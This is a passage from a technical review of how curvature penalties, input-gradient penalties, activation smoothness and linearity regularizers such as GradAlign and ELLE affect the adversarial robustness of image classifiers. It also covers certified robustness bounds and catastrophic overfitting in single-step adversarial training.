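The experiment shows that a network can have much lower curvature than usual and remain almost as easy to fool, but not that a small gradient is enough on its own. The gradient penalty also lowered normalized curvature, from 271 to 89, as expected from the Hessian formula, and every robust network in the table has both a small gradient and fairly low normalized curvature. Separating the effects of the two would require a network with a small gradient and high normalized curvature, which this comparison doesn't include.

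With a curvature of 70, the gradient can still change by about seven times its own length over a distance of 0.1, so the loss is far from linear within the attack radius. A defender of the curvature explanation could also reply, then, that 70 isn't low enough. But adversarial training lowered curvature only to 64, and the resulting network was robust.

The radii are also small. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 can move a CIFAR image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.7, 17 times the radius in the table. Curvature could matter more at such distances. The results are averages of only two runs, though a gap of more than 20 points is much larger than the variation between runs.

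Srinivas and colleagues also tried two of the attacks in AutoAttack, but did not state the radius. Under the targeted version of APGD, the ordinary network had 22.1% accuracy and the low-curvature network 23.7%. The gradient penalty reached 50.3%, CURE 50.1% and adversarial training 55.2%. Under Square Attack, the low-curvature network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. The pattern in the table therefore also appears under attacks other than PGD. Adding a gradient penalty to CURE raised its accuracy under targeted APGD to 60.8%, above adversarial training, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. This suggests that CURE alone left the loss steeper than it could have been.

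Under adversarial training, lowering the curvature of the activations can reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks with a family of smooth activations whose maximum second derivative they could set. Accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when this value was between about 4 and 10, and it fell on both sides. Standard softplus, at 0.25, is far below that range. They argue that activations too close to linear limit what the network can represent. They ran each setting only once, but the peak appeared with three methods of adversarial training, two architectures and two datasets. Their explanation for the decline at high values concerns curvature with respect to the weights rather than the input image, so it doesn't bear directly on the tests above.

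### Steadier gradients and explanations

Low curvature does make the gradient more stable. This matters to people who use gradients to explain a network's decisions, for example with a map that highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) showed that someone can change such a map drastically by moving the picture along a surface on which the network's output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface, so it can change direction quickly only where the surface bends sharply. With softplus activations, the paper's bound on the change is proportional to β, so a smaller β, which makes the activation smoother, gives steadier maps. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) also addresses unstable explanations, using the closed-form Hessian of a ReLU network.

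Srinivas and colleagues added random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1 to their images and measured the relative change in the gradient. The network with both low curvature and a gradient penalty had gradients about ten times more stable than the ordinary network's, and its normalized curvature was about eleven times lower. Normalized curvature therefore predicted gradient stability well, even though it predicted robust accuracy poorly.

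Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, obtained steadier explanations without any penalty by training with a larger learning rate. Training with large steps tends to end in regions where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. Under several simplifying assumptions, they proved that this flatness leads to lower curvature with respect to the input image. They then searched for small perturbations that changed the explanation's direction, and scored the change on a scale from 0 to about 2. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the average score of a ResNet-50 fell from 0.61 to 0.10, and its accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. What they call explicit curvature regularization did about as well, at 0.11, but took roughly four times as long to train. Despite its name, this method penalises the size of the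 input gradient.

Replacing a trained ResNet-50's activations with smoother ones brought the score to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing. Stable gradients are therefore not evidence that a network performs its task well. The benefit also depends on the kind of explanation. Many researchers explain a transformer's decisions with its attention weights, which show how strongly the network relates different parts of the picture. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that larger learning rates often did not stabilise these attention maps and could make them more sensitive, because the weights in each set must sum to one.

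### Guarantees from a limit on curvature

Low curvature also helps to certify a picture, which means proving that no perturbation within a given radius can change its predicted label. Adversarial training provides no such certificate, since we know its robustness only from attacks that failed. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear classifier to illustrate that a model can be certifiable without being robust. A simple formula gives each input's distance to the decision boundary, so every prediction can be certified, but the classifier is still easy to fool if those distances are tiny.

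A guarantee needs a limit on curvature that holds everywhere the attacker might go, which the estimates in CURE and LLR don't provide. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, computed one for fully connected networks with smooth activations. Let f be the lead of the true class's score over a rival's, and suppose that every eigenvalue of its Hessian lies between m < 0 and M > 0 at every possible input. To find the nearest point x′ at which the two scores tie, they minimise

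½‖x′ − x‖² + η f(x′)

for a chosen number η. The Hessian of this expression is I + η∇²f, where I is the identity matrix. If η lies between −1/M and −1/m, none of its eigenvalues can be negative, so the problem is convex and a computer can solve it reliably. Each such η gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary. If the best η leads to a point where the scores tie exactly, that point is provably the closest one. A lower curvature limit widens the range of η and tends to produce larger certificates.

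The curvature limit is calculated from the weights and the largest slope and bend of the activation function. Singla and Feizi added it to the training loss as a penalty. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained normally had an average certificate of 0.005, which is too small to be useful, and a small penalty raised that to 1.05. The share of pictures certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from zero to 89.6%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. Part of this increase comes from a tighter limit rather than greater robustness, because the limit greatly overestimates the true curvature in deep networks and the penalty reduces that overestimate. The penalty also pushes down the slope, because the curvature limit contains products of the weight matrices' norms, which also limit how steep the scores can be.

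In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024) extended the approach to convolutional and residual networks and replaced the search over η with a formula. If the true class leads by f, the slope of that lead at the picture is a, and K limits its curvature everywhere, the certified radius is

(√(a² + 2Kf) − a) / K

taking the smallest value over all rival classes. This has the same form as the lower bound that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived for CURE. There it described a quadratic approximation, but here it is a guarantee, because K holds at every input. The older way to certify a network divides the lead by the steepest slope that could occur anywhere. Suppose that the lead is 1, the slope at the picture is 0.5 and the steepest possible slope is 1. The older method certifies a radius of 1. The formula certifies 1.24 if K is 0.5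 but only 0.78 if K is 2, so using curvature pays off only when the limit on it is low.

On CIFAR-10, Entesari and colleagues certified 52.1% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 with a six-layer fully connected network, compared with 42.7% for an earlier method based on slope limits. With another six-layer network, they certified 47.16% of test images at the same radius, and accuracy under a PGD attack was 48.46%, so the network's true robust accuracy is known to within 1.3 points. However, its accuracy on clean images was only 56.19%.

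## How much robustness comes from small input gradients alone?

In the CIFAR-100 comparison, penalizing the size of the input gradient made a network about as robust as CURE did. Researchers had proposed such penalties years before CURE and LLR, and the rationale for them comes from treating the loss as linear.

### From the worst loss to a gradient penalty

If the loss is linear within the radius, a perturbation δ raises it by g·δ, the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all the inputs. The best perturbation within an ℓ∞ radius is then the FGSM step, which adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss for each input, so

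max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the attacker has an ℓ2 limit instead, the best perturbation points straight along g, and the loss rises by ε times the ordinary length of g.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this approximation to connect FGSM training with gradient penalties. One common form of FGSM training averages the loss on the clean picture and the loss on its FGSM copy. Substituting the approximation gives

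½ [L(x) + L(x + ε · sign(g))] ≈ L(x) + (ε/2) · ‖g‖₁

For a small enough ε, training on both pictures is therefore the same as training on the clean one with a gradient penalty of weight ε/2. At larger ε the two methods differ, and a model can satisfy either one without becoming robust. With FGSM training, the loss can still have the sharp bends described earlier, while with the penalty, it can be flat at the clean picture and climb steeply a short distance away.

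Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the "too linear" argument from the first section, in which an attacker shifts a linear score by εmn. That shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs n only if the average weight size m stays fixed. Initial weights are usually scaled like 1/√n, which makes the shift grow like √n, so four times as many pixels would double it. They proved that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient also grows like √n in most standard architectures before training, and they found the same growth after training unless they regularized strongly.

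In their experiments, the average gradient norm closely predicted vulnerability. But it differed strikingly between training and test images, and they suggest that away from the training data a network's gradients may revert to what they were before training. A penalty that flattens the loss at the training images may therefore improve robustness less on new images.

### Why researchers judged the penalty inferior

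Drucker and Le Cun introduced a penalty on the squared input gradient in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. They called it double backpropagation because one backward pass computes the gradient with respect to the input and another differentiates the result with respect to the weights. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested the penalty as a defence on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces. The penalized networks resisted perturbations computed on other networks, and at large radii they were usually more resistant than networks trained on FGSM examples. But the penalized networks seemed vulnerable to perturbations computed on them directly.

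Researchers also suspected that such penalties caused gradient masking, since attacks have little to follow when gradients are small. Ross and Doshi-Velez saw masking with defensive distillation, a different defence that trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. On two of the three datasets, the distilled networks' gradients rounded to zero, and FGSM usually left the images unchanged. The gradient penalty did not have this effect. Perturbations computed on the penalised networks fooled all the other networks equally well, so the penalised networks' gradients still pointed towards real weaknesses.

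Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, acknowledged that gradient penalties had not yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training, and tried to change that. They began by working out when a penalty on slope is enough. Suppose that an attacker can move any distance r but pays a cost of r²/(2s), so that a larger s makes attacks cheaper. If no eigenvalue of the input Hessian exceeds C anywhere, moving a distance r raises the loss by at most r‖g‖ + ½Cr². Choosing the best r shows that the attacker's gain, after paying the cost, is at most

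s‖g‖² / (2(1 − sC)), provided that sC < 1

This penalizes the squared gradient with a weight that depends on the curvature C. With s = 0.5, the weight is 0.25 if C is 0 and 0.5 if C is 1, and it grows without limit as C approaches 2. A gradient penalty can therefore limit the loss under attack only if the curvature is already small enough.

To avoid double backpropagation, which is slow on large networks, Finlay and Oberman estimated the slope from two values of the loss:

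‖g‖² ≈ ((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)², where d is the gradient scaled to length 1

Against ℓ∞ attacks, they used the sign of the gradient, scaled to the same length. They argue that the error in this estimate helps because training also reduces it, which makes the loss more linear. But their step h was only 0.01. Spread over 3,072 inputs scaled from 0 to 1, that changes each input by about a twentieth of the gap between adjacent brightness levels, so any such benefit must be confined to points very close to the original image.

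The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for networks with ReLU activations. They ran four attacks, one of which didn't use gradients, on 1,000 images and used the most successful attack for each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
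| Adversarial, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as better by about five points. That fits the network trained at radius 2/255, which beats the penalised one in all three accuracy columns. The network trained at 8/255 leads the penalised one by 12.7 points at that radius, but its clean accuracy is 7.3 points lower. The penalty produced substantial robustness in less than half the training time, but it was the weaker method. On ImageNet, a penalised ResNet-50 included the right class in its top five predictions for 47.2% of images at 2/255 and only 4.1% at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman lacked the resources to train an adversarial network for comparison.

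### What repeated attack steps add

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, gave a theoretical reason to expect a gradient penalty to fall short. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, a perturbation δ changes the class scores by exactly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian from the previous section. The *operator norm*

‖J‖ₚ,q = max over ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖Jv‖q

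is the largest change in the scores, measured in the ℓq norm, that an input change of ℓp length 1 can produce. When p and q are both 2, it equals the largest singular value of J.

The usual way to compute this value is the power method. It starts from a random v, multiplies it by J and then by the transpose of J, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats until v settles on the direction that J stretches most. A PGD attack resembles this procedure. Each step runs forward through the network to the scores and back to the picture, and then returns the result to the permitted radius. Roth and colleagues proved that PGD-based adversarial training is equivalent to penalising the operator norm under these conditions:

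- The whole region within radius ε lies inside one linear piece of the network.
- The attack maximises the ℓq distance between the clean and the perturbed scores, instead of the cross-entropy loss.
- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so that only the latest gradient determines the perturbation.
- Each of p and q is 1, 2 or ∞.

Adversarial training in practice uses cross-entropy and small steps, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the path to an adversarial example usually crosses many linear pieces. Roth and colleagues argue that the equivalence still holds approximately wherever J stays nearly constant within the radius. On CIFAR-10, they found that J was nearly constant for adversarially trained networks but much less so for ordinary ones. The theorem is therefore more accurate for a network that training has already made nearly linear than for the earlier stages of that training.

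They also trained networks with a penalty on the largest singular value at each image, choosing its weight to match the clean accuracy of adversarial training. Under a ten-step attack, the two kinds of network were equally robust. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the penalty needs repeated passes to find v, takes as much computation as adversarial training and, in the form they preferred, compares the scores at x with those at x + εv. Limiting each layer's singular values separately, independently of the images, hardly improved robustness.

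Roth and colleagues conclude that neither a gradient penalty nor FGSM training protects well against PGD, because the input gradient comes from a single backward pass and generally doesn't point in the direction that the Jacobian J stretches most. But moving in that direction doesn't always change the predicted class. For example, suppose raising one input by 1 adds 3 to the scores of both "cat" and "dog", while raising another input by 1 adds 1 to "cat" and takes 1 from "dog". J stretches the first input most, but changing it never alters which class leads. The cross-entropy gradient is zero for that input and lies entirely along the second, which is the only one an attacker can use. With two classes and linear scores, a single gradient step is the best attack. Repeated steps help when there are more classes, since the easiest wrong class to reach can change between steps, and when the scores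 are nonlinear.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a more recent method that also penalises the network's sensitivity along a few directions instead of running a full attack. The method recomputes these directions at each training step. For networks with 784 inputs, removing the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions it used eliminated about two thirds of the perturbation's effect, while removing the part along seven random directions had almost no effect. Training takes about as much compute as 2.8 PGD steps, but multi-step adversarial training remains substantially better when there is enough compute for many steps.

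### A gradient penalty on a modern network

The most favourable evidence for gradient penalties comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024). They trained a Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations, on ImageNet with the objective

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁

with ε = 4/255. Before a picture enters the network, its pixel values are in effect divided by σ = 0.225, so ε/σ is the attack radius in the network's own units. Dividing the whole objective by 0.8 leaves L(x) + 1.5 · (ε/σ) · ‖g‖₁, which is the first-order estimate of the worst loss at a radius of 6/255. The penalty is thus half as strong again as the derivation would suggest for an attack at 4/255.

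Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared this network with one trained on three-step PGD examples at radius 4/255. Both started from a normally trained network. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

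At 4/255, the penalised network reaches 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy without training on any perturbed images. The gap between them is 0.4 percentage points at 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Under 100-step PGD, it keeps growing at larger radii but stays below ten points up to 32/255. This pattern is expected if the penalty controls the gradient at the image but not what happens farther away. The gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 might be larger if the adversarially trained network had trained at those radii.

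An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Adversarial training with three-step PGD adds six passes, for a total of eight, while training with the gradient penalty takes five in total. A batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty, 63% of the 2.94 seconds it took with adversarial training. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the weight on the loss to 0.6 increased robust accuracy to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

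Gradient masking doesn't explain the penalised network's robustness. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked the network directly, its accuracy fell to about 54%, but when they used the same attack to compute perturbations on the adversarially trained network, the penalised network kept 63.59% accuracy. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks fooled the penalised network on only another 0.02% of images. The penalised network also avoided the collapse seen in FGSM training, which is nearly equivalent to the penalty at small radii. Late in training, a Swin-B trained on FGSM examples had 52% accuracy under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD.

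On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small residual network had 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was about eight points higher with the penalty. The adversarial baseline is weak, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues obtained 46.95% with ten-step PGD in the study of single-step training described earlier.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

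As on CIFAR-100, penalising the gradient also lowered the curvature. On ImageNet test images, the average gradient length fell from 28.7 in the ordinary Swin-B to 0.31 in the penalised one. The average size of the largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from about a million to 0.79, and normalized curvature fell from about 10,000 to 2.15. The 51.58% therefore shows how much robustness a gradient penalty can produce, but not how much a small gradient would produce if the curvature stayed high.

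In the adversarially trained network, the same three averages were 0.31, 0.75 and 2.17. The two networks had almost identical slope and curvature at the pictures themselves, yet one was 4.5 points more robust. The values vary widely between pictures, but the averages make it unlikely that slope or curvature at the picture itself explains the gap.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared a gradient-penalised network with an adversarially trained one by moving 1,000 images step by step towards versions perturbed by five-step PGD. Very close to the clean image, the adversarially trained network had the higher loss. Farther along, the penalised network's gradient and normalized curvature grew faster, and its loss became higher. Adversarial training keeps the loss low at the far end of this path, where the gradient penalty has no direct influence.

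If this is the reason for the gap, penalising the gradient at points away from the original images should help. Adding random noise to the images before computing the penalty raised robust accuracy only from 51.66% to 52.04%. Computing the penalty at adversarial examples gave 56.49%, slightly above adversarial training's 56.12%. But that run added only one epoch to a network that had already finished adversarial training, so most of its robustness came from the earlier training.

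The penalised network also tended to have smaller gradients on pictures that it misclassified even without an attack. Those pictures already count as errors, so flattening the loss around them can't raise robust accuracy. The same paper tested a penalty on the gradient's direction instead of its size, which also produced some robustness.

### Why the penalty needs smooth activations

This gradient penalty closely resembles earlier ones, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested whether activation functions explain its better result. They took a ResNet-50 already trained normally on ImageNet and replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU, which are shaped roughly like ReLU but curve smoothly where ReLU has a corner. The swap reduced clean accuracy to zero, so they first retrained every network, including the one that kept ReLU, for three epochs in the ordinary way. Then they trained copies of each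 network for 50 epochs with each method. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% / 6.82% | 59.46% / 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% / 30.00% | 59.34% / 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% / 30.58% | 60.58% / 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23.2 points for models trained with the gradient penalty and by one point for adversarially trained models. With a smooth activation, models trained with the penalty came within three points of the adversarially trained models in robust accuracy and had slightly higher clean accuracy.

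The first of two plausible explanations concerns what the penalty measures. In a ReLU network, a small gradient at an image guarantees nothing about the gradient outside the linear region containing that image, as Finlay and Oberman had warned. With a smooth activation, the gradient changes continuously, and if it changes slowly enough, keeping it small at the image also keeps it small nearby.

The second explanation concerns training. A single unit that computes a · ReLU(wx + b) from one input x has slope aw when wx + b is positive and 0 when it is negative. Lowering b far enough would switch the unit off for a given picture and remove its slope. But a small change in b leaves the slope unchanged, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to b is zero and gradient descent never finds this solution. It can only shrink a and w, which also weakens the unit on pictures where its output is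 useful. With softplus in place of ReLU, the slope is aw multiplied by a factor that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as wx + b increases. Every change in b then changes the penalty a little, so gradient descent can adjust b to reduce it.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues favour an explanation of this second kind, and their results support it. The ReLU network's clean accuracy fell to 16.94%, which suggests that training itself failed. If creases beyond the picture were the only problem, the network should have classified clean pictures well and failed under attack.

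A gradient penalty can still be useful with ReLU, since Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU and reached 41.3% robust accuracy at 8/255. The failure on ImageNet may depend on the strength of the penalty and the training recipe. Even with smooth activations, training collapsed unless Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and began with a very low learning rate. They suggest that poor choices of optimiser and learning rate may also have held back earlier work.

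### Activation curvature in adversarial training

Adversarial training works with ReLU, but the shape of the activation still affects how well its robustness carries over to new pictures. In long runs, robust accuracy often keeps rising on the training pictures while it falls on test pictures, a problem known as robust overfitting. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, linked this to the activation's largest second derivative. For a network with one hidden layer and a single score f(x) = w₂ᵀσ(W₁x), where σ is the activation, the input Hessian of the score is

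∇²f = W₁ᵀ · diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) · W₁

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. With the weights fixed, halving σ″ everywhere halves the Hessian. Singla and colleagues also measured the largest input-Hessian eigenvalue in adversarially trained ResNet-18s, and it was larger for activations that bend more sharply.

The table gives robust accuracy at the end of training at radius 8/255, first on training images and then on test images. Among the smooth activations, LiSHT (x · tanh(x)) has the largest second derivative and SiLU has the smallest.

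| Activation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.27% / 47.21% | 93.58% / 18.62% |
| ReLU | 82.46% / 49.25% | 79.87% / 18.81% |
| GeLU | 65.45% / 49.31% | 57.96% / 21.56% |
| SiLU | 56.15% / 48.91% | 37.81% / 24.29% |

Lower activation curvature greatly reduces the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it does so almost entirely by lowering training accuracy, and test accuracy barely changes between ReLU, GeLU and SiLU. On CIFAR-100, SiLU finishes training with test accuracy 5.5 points above ReLU's. But when the best network from each run is kept, ReLU reaches 25.91% and SiLU 25.82%, so SiLU's benefit is mainly that it doesn't need early stopping. Avoiding the overfitting doesn't require a smooth activation, because Singla and colleagues also did it with leaky ReLU, which has a corner, by making its two slopes similar enough.

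The 2026 study by Yu and colleagues, in which robustness peaked at a maximum second derivative between 4 and 10, seems to favour sharper activations. One of the families they tested is

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

which is SiLU when α is 1 and approaches ReLU as α grows. Its largest second derivative is α/2. They trained ResNet-18s adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. SiLU scored 48.08%, ReLU 51.37% and GeLU 51.69%. With α = 14, which gives a maximum second derivative of 7, the network scored 54.79%, and its clean accuracy was also two points higher than with ReLU. The best activation was therefore close to ReLU with a slightly rounded corner.

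The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Singla and colleagues found that low-curvature activations reduce overfitting. They did not find that these activations raise the best robust accuracy, and in their CIFAR-10 results SiLU was no better than ReLU on test images.

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor results for α below 4 to limits on what a network with gentle activations can represent, but this explanation is harder to accept. The activation with α = 14 equals SiLU(14x)/14, so a SiLU network can compute exactly the same function by multiplying each unit's input by 14 and dividing its output by 14. Since both networks can represent the same classifiers, the 6.7-point gap between them must arise because training finds different ones.

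## Why does single-step adversarial training collapse when local linearity is lost?

FGSM training needs one extra gradient per update, compared with ten for ten-step PGD training. Training with FGSM often works for many epochs and then fails within a single one. The network still resists FGSM attacks but loses nearly all of its accuracy under PGD attacks. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting*, and the most common explanation is a sudden loss of local linearity. If that explanation is right, a penalty that keeps the loss locally linear should prevent the collapse.

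### What happens during the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 and tested it throughout training. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the two attacks had been almost equally strong, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

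They also tracked *gradient alignment*, the average over pictures x and random perturbations η within the radius of

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch.

FGSM depends on this alignment because it chooses its perturbation from the gradient at the original image. If the gradient is constant throughout the neighbourhood, the loss is linear there and the FGSM step reaches its maximum. Because FGSM uses only the signs of the derivatives, the step still reaches the maximum if the derivatives change in size but keep their signs. Once signs change, the step can end at a point where the loss is low even though it is high nearby. As in the earlier comparison of LLR with adversarial training, the update then has almost no error to correct, so the curvature can persist.

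This account fits the earlier finding by Qin and colleagues that γ, the worst error of the linear prediction, was about a hundred times larger after training with one or two attack steps than with four or more.

### How one filter can destroy linearity

Catastrophic overfitting can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at radius 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. Each filter computes a weighted sum of every 3 × 3 patch of the image, and a ReLU then sets negative results to zero. After the collapse, one filter had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector that subtracts neighbouring pixels from one another, which amplifies fine noise. Its weights, and the weights applied to its output, had grown much larger than those of the other three filters.

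On a clean picture, this filter's output was negative at most positions, so the ReLU switched it off there. A little random noise switched it on at nearly half of them. Only positions that are switched on contribute to the gradient, so the gradients with and without noise came from largely different parts of the picture. For a network with one filter and output weights of equal size, the alignment is

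n_both / √(n_clean · n_noisy)

where n_clean and n_noisy count the active positions in each version of the picture and n_both counts those active in both. If the filter is active at 20 positions on the clean picture and 500 on the noisy one, with 10 in common, the alignment is 10/√(20 · 500), or 0.1. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the Laplace-like filter to zero in the trained network, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. They couldn't find particular filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

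Networks start out fairly linear, so training creates this nonlinearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a randomly initialised single-layer network with many filters and patches has an alignment of at least 0.5, and their ResNet-18 started at 0.85.

### Keeping the gradients aligned

To prevent the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty called GradAlign to FGSM training:

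1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

It doesn't require searching for a worst-case point, but it does require differentiating through input gradients, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Data and radius | FGSM | FGSM and GradAlign | Two-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
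| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.02% | 47.58% | 48.43% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0.00% | 28.88% | 9.92% | 33.24% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 0.04% | 42.08% | 47.28% | 52.08% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 0.00% | 24.04% | 14.30% | 38.32% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse in every row, but the networks remained less robust than those trained with ten-step PGD, by 2.5 points in the first row and 14.3 in the last. AutoAttack reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracies to 44.54% and 20.56%. Training did not collapse even at 32/255, although the network classified only 23% of clean images correctly. GradAlign brought no benefit where FGSM training doesn't collapse, as on ImageNet at 2/255 and 4/255.

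GradAlign is a purer test of linearity than CURE because it ignores the length of the gradient, so it doesn't reward a network for becoming less steep. For a two-class linear score, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss changes length from input to input but always points in the same direction. GradAlign's penalty is therefore zero, while CURE's, as shown earlier, can be positive.

GradAlign did not significantly improve robustness when used without FGSM training. Similarly, the low-curvature networks described earlier remained almost as easy to fool as ordinary ones. In single-step training, the network becomes robust by training on adversarial examples, and GradAlign's penalty keeps the attack that generates them effective.

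Andriushchenko and Flammarion also combined FGSM training with other penalties on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, a penalty on the squared gradient gave 46.69% and CURE gave 47.25%, both close to GradAlign. At 16/255, CURE still reached 25.38%, but the gradient penalty averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11 points, so some runs probably collapsed. Reducing steepness therefore prevents collapse at a large radius less reliably than stabilising the gradient does.

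### Measuring linearity with three points

ELLE, the penalty by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, avoids differentiating through input gradients. As described earlier, it compares the loss at three points on a line. For random end points x_a and x_b and a random α between 0 and 1, the third point is x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b, and the penalty is

[L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(x_a) − αL(x_b)]²

A linear loss makes the bracket zero. For a smooth loss, Abad Rocamora and colleagues proved that

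L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(x_a) − αL(x_b) ≈ −½ α(1 − α) · vᵀHv, where v = x_b − x_a

with H the input Hessian at x_c and an error of third order in the distance between the points. For example, suppose that the loss is 0.2 at one end, 1.0 at the other and 0.4 halfway between. A straight line would predict 0.6, so the bracket is −0.2 and vᵀHv is about 1.6. ELLE is therefore a penalty on the squared curvature in random directions, and it also detects creases that lie between the points.

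Training took 6.29 minutes with ELLE, 5.06 with FGSM alone and 15.89 with GradAlign, though ELLE needs more memory for the extra points. A variant, ELLE-A, applies the penalty at full strength whenever the error is unusually large, then gradually reduces it. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.78% with ELLE, 44.32% with ELLE-A and 44.66% with GradAlign. At 16/255, all three were between 17% and 19%, compared with 24.77% for ten-step PGD training. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) had already proposed another linearity penalty for the same purpose, combined with a scaled attack step.

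Some methods avoid the collapse at a small radius or in a short run but fail at a larger radius or in a longer run. To test for this, Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained wide residual networks for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and compared ELLE with N-FGSM, a 2022 method that adds random noise of up to 2ε to each input before taking the FGSM step. At 8/255, N-FGSM had slightly higher accuracy under 20-step PGD, 41.86% against ELLE's 39.41%. At 16/255, ELLE had the higher accuracy, 18.82% against 13.75%. At 26/255, N-FGSM's accuracy collapsed to 0.00%, while ELLE's was 14.25%.

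Adding the ELLE-A penalty to a failing method gives more direct evidence. GAT, which penalises changes in the scores under random perturbations, had 0.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255. Adding ELLE-A raised this to 13.83%. Clean accuracy fell from 78.5% to 65.7%, as expected when training becomes adversarial again.

ELLE doesn't fully prevent collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reports results from a benchmark that trains fast methods for 100 epochs under one protocol. ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a standard deviation of 25 points. That spread suggests that at least one run collapsed, even though Abad Rocamora and colleagues had seen no failures at this radius.

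### Is the loss of linearity a cause or a symptom?

The collapse can't happen while the loss stays linear, because FGSM and PGD would then be equally strong. It is harder to explain why training makes the loss nonlinear.

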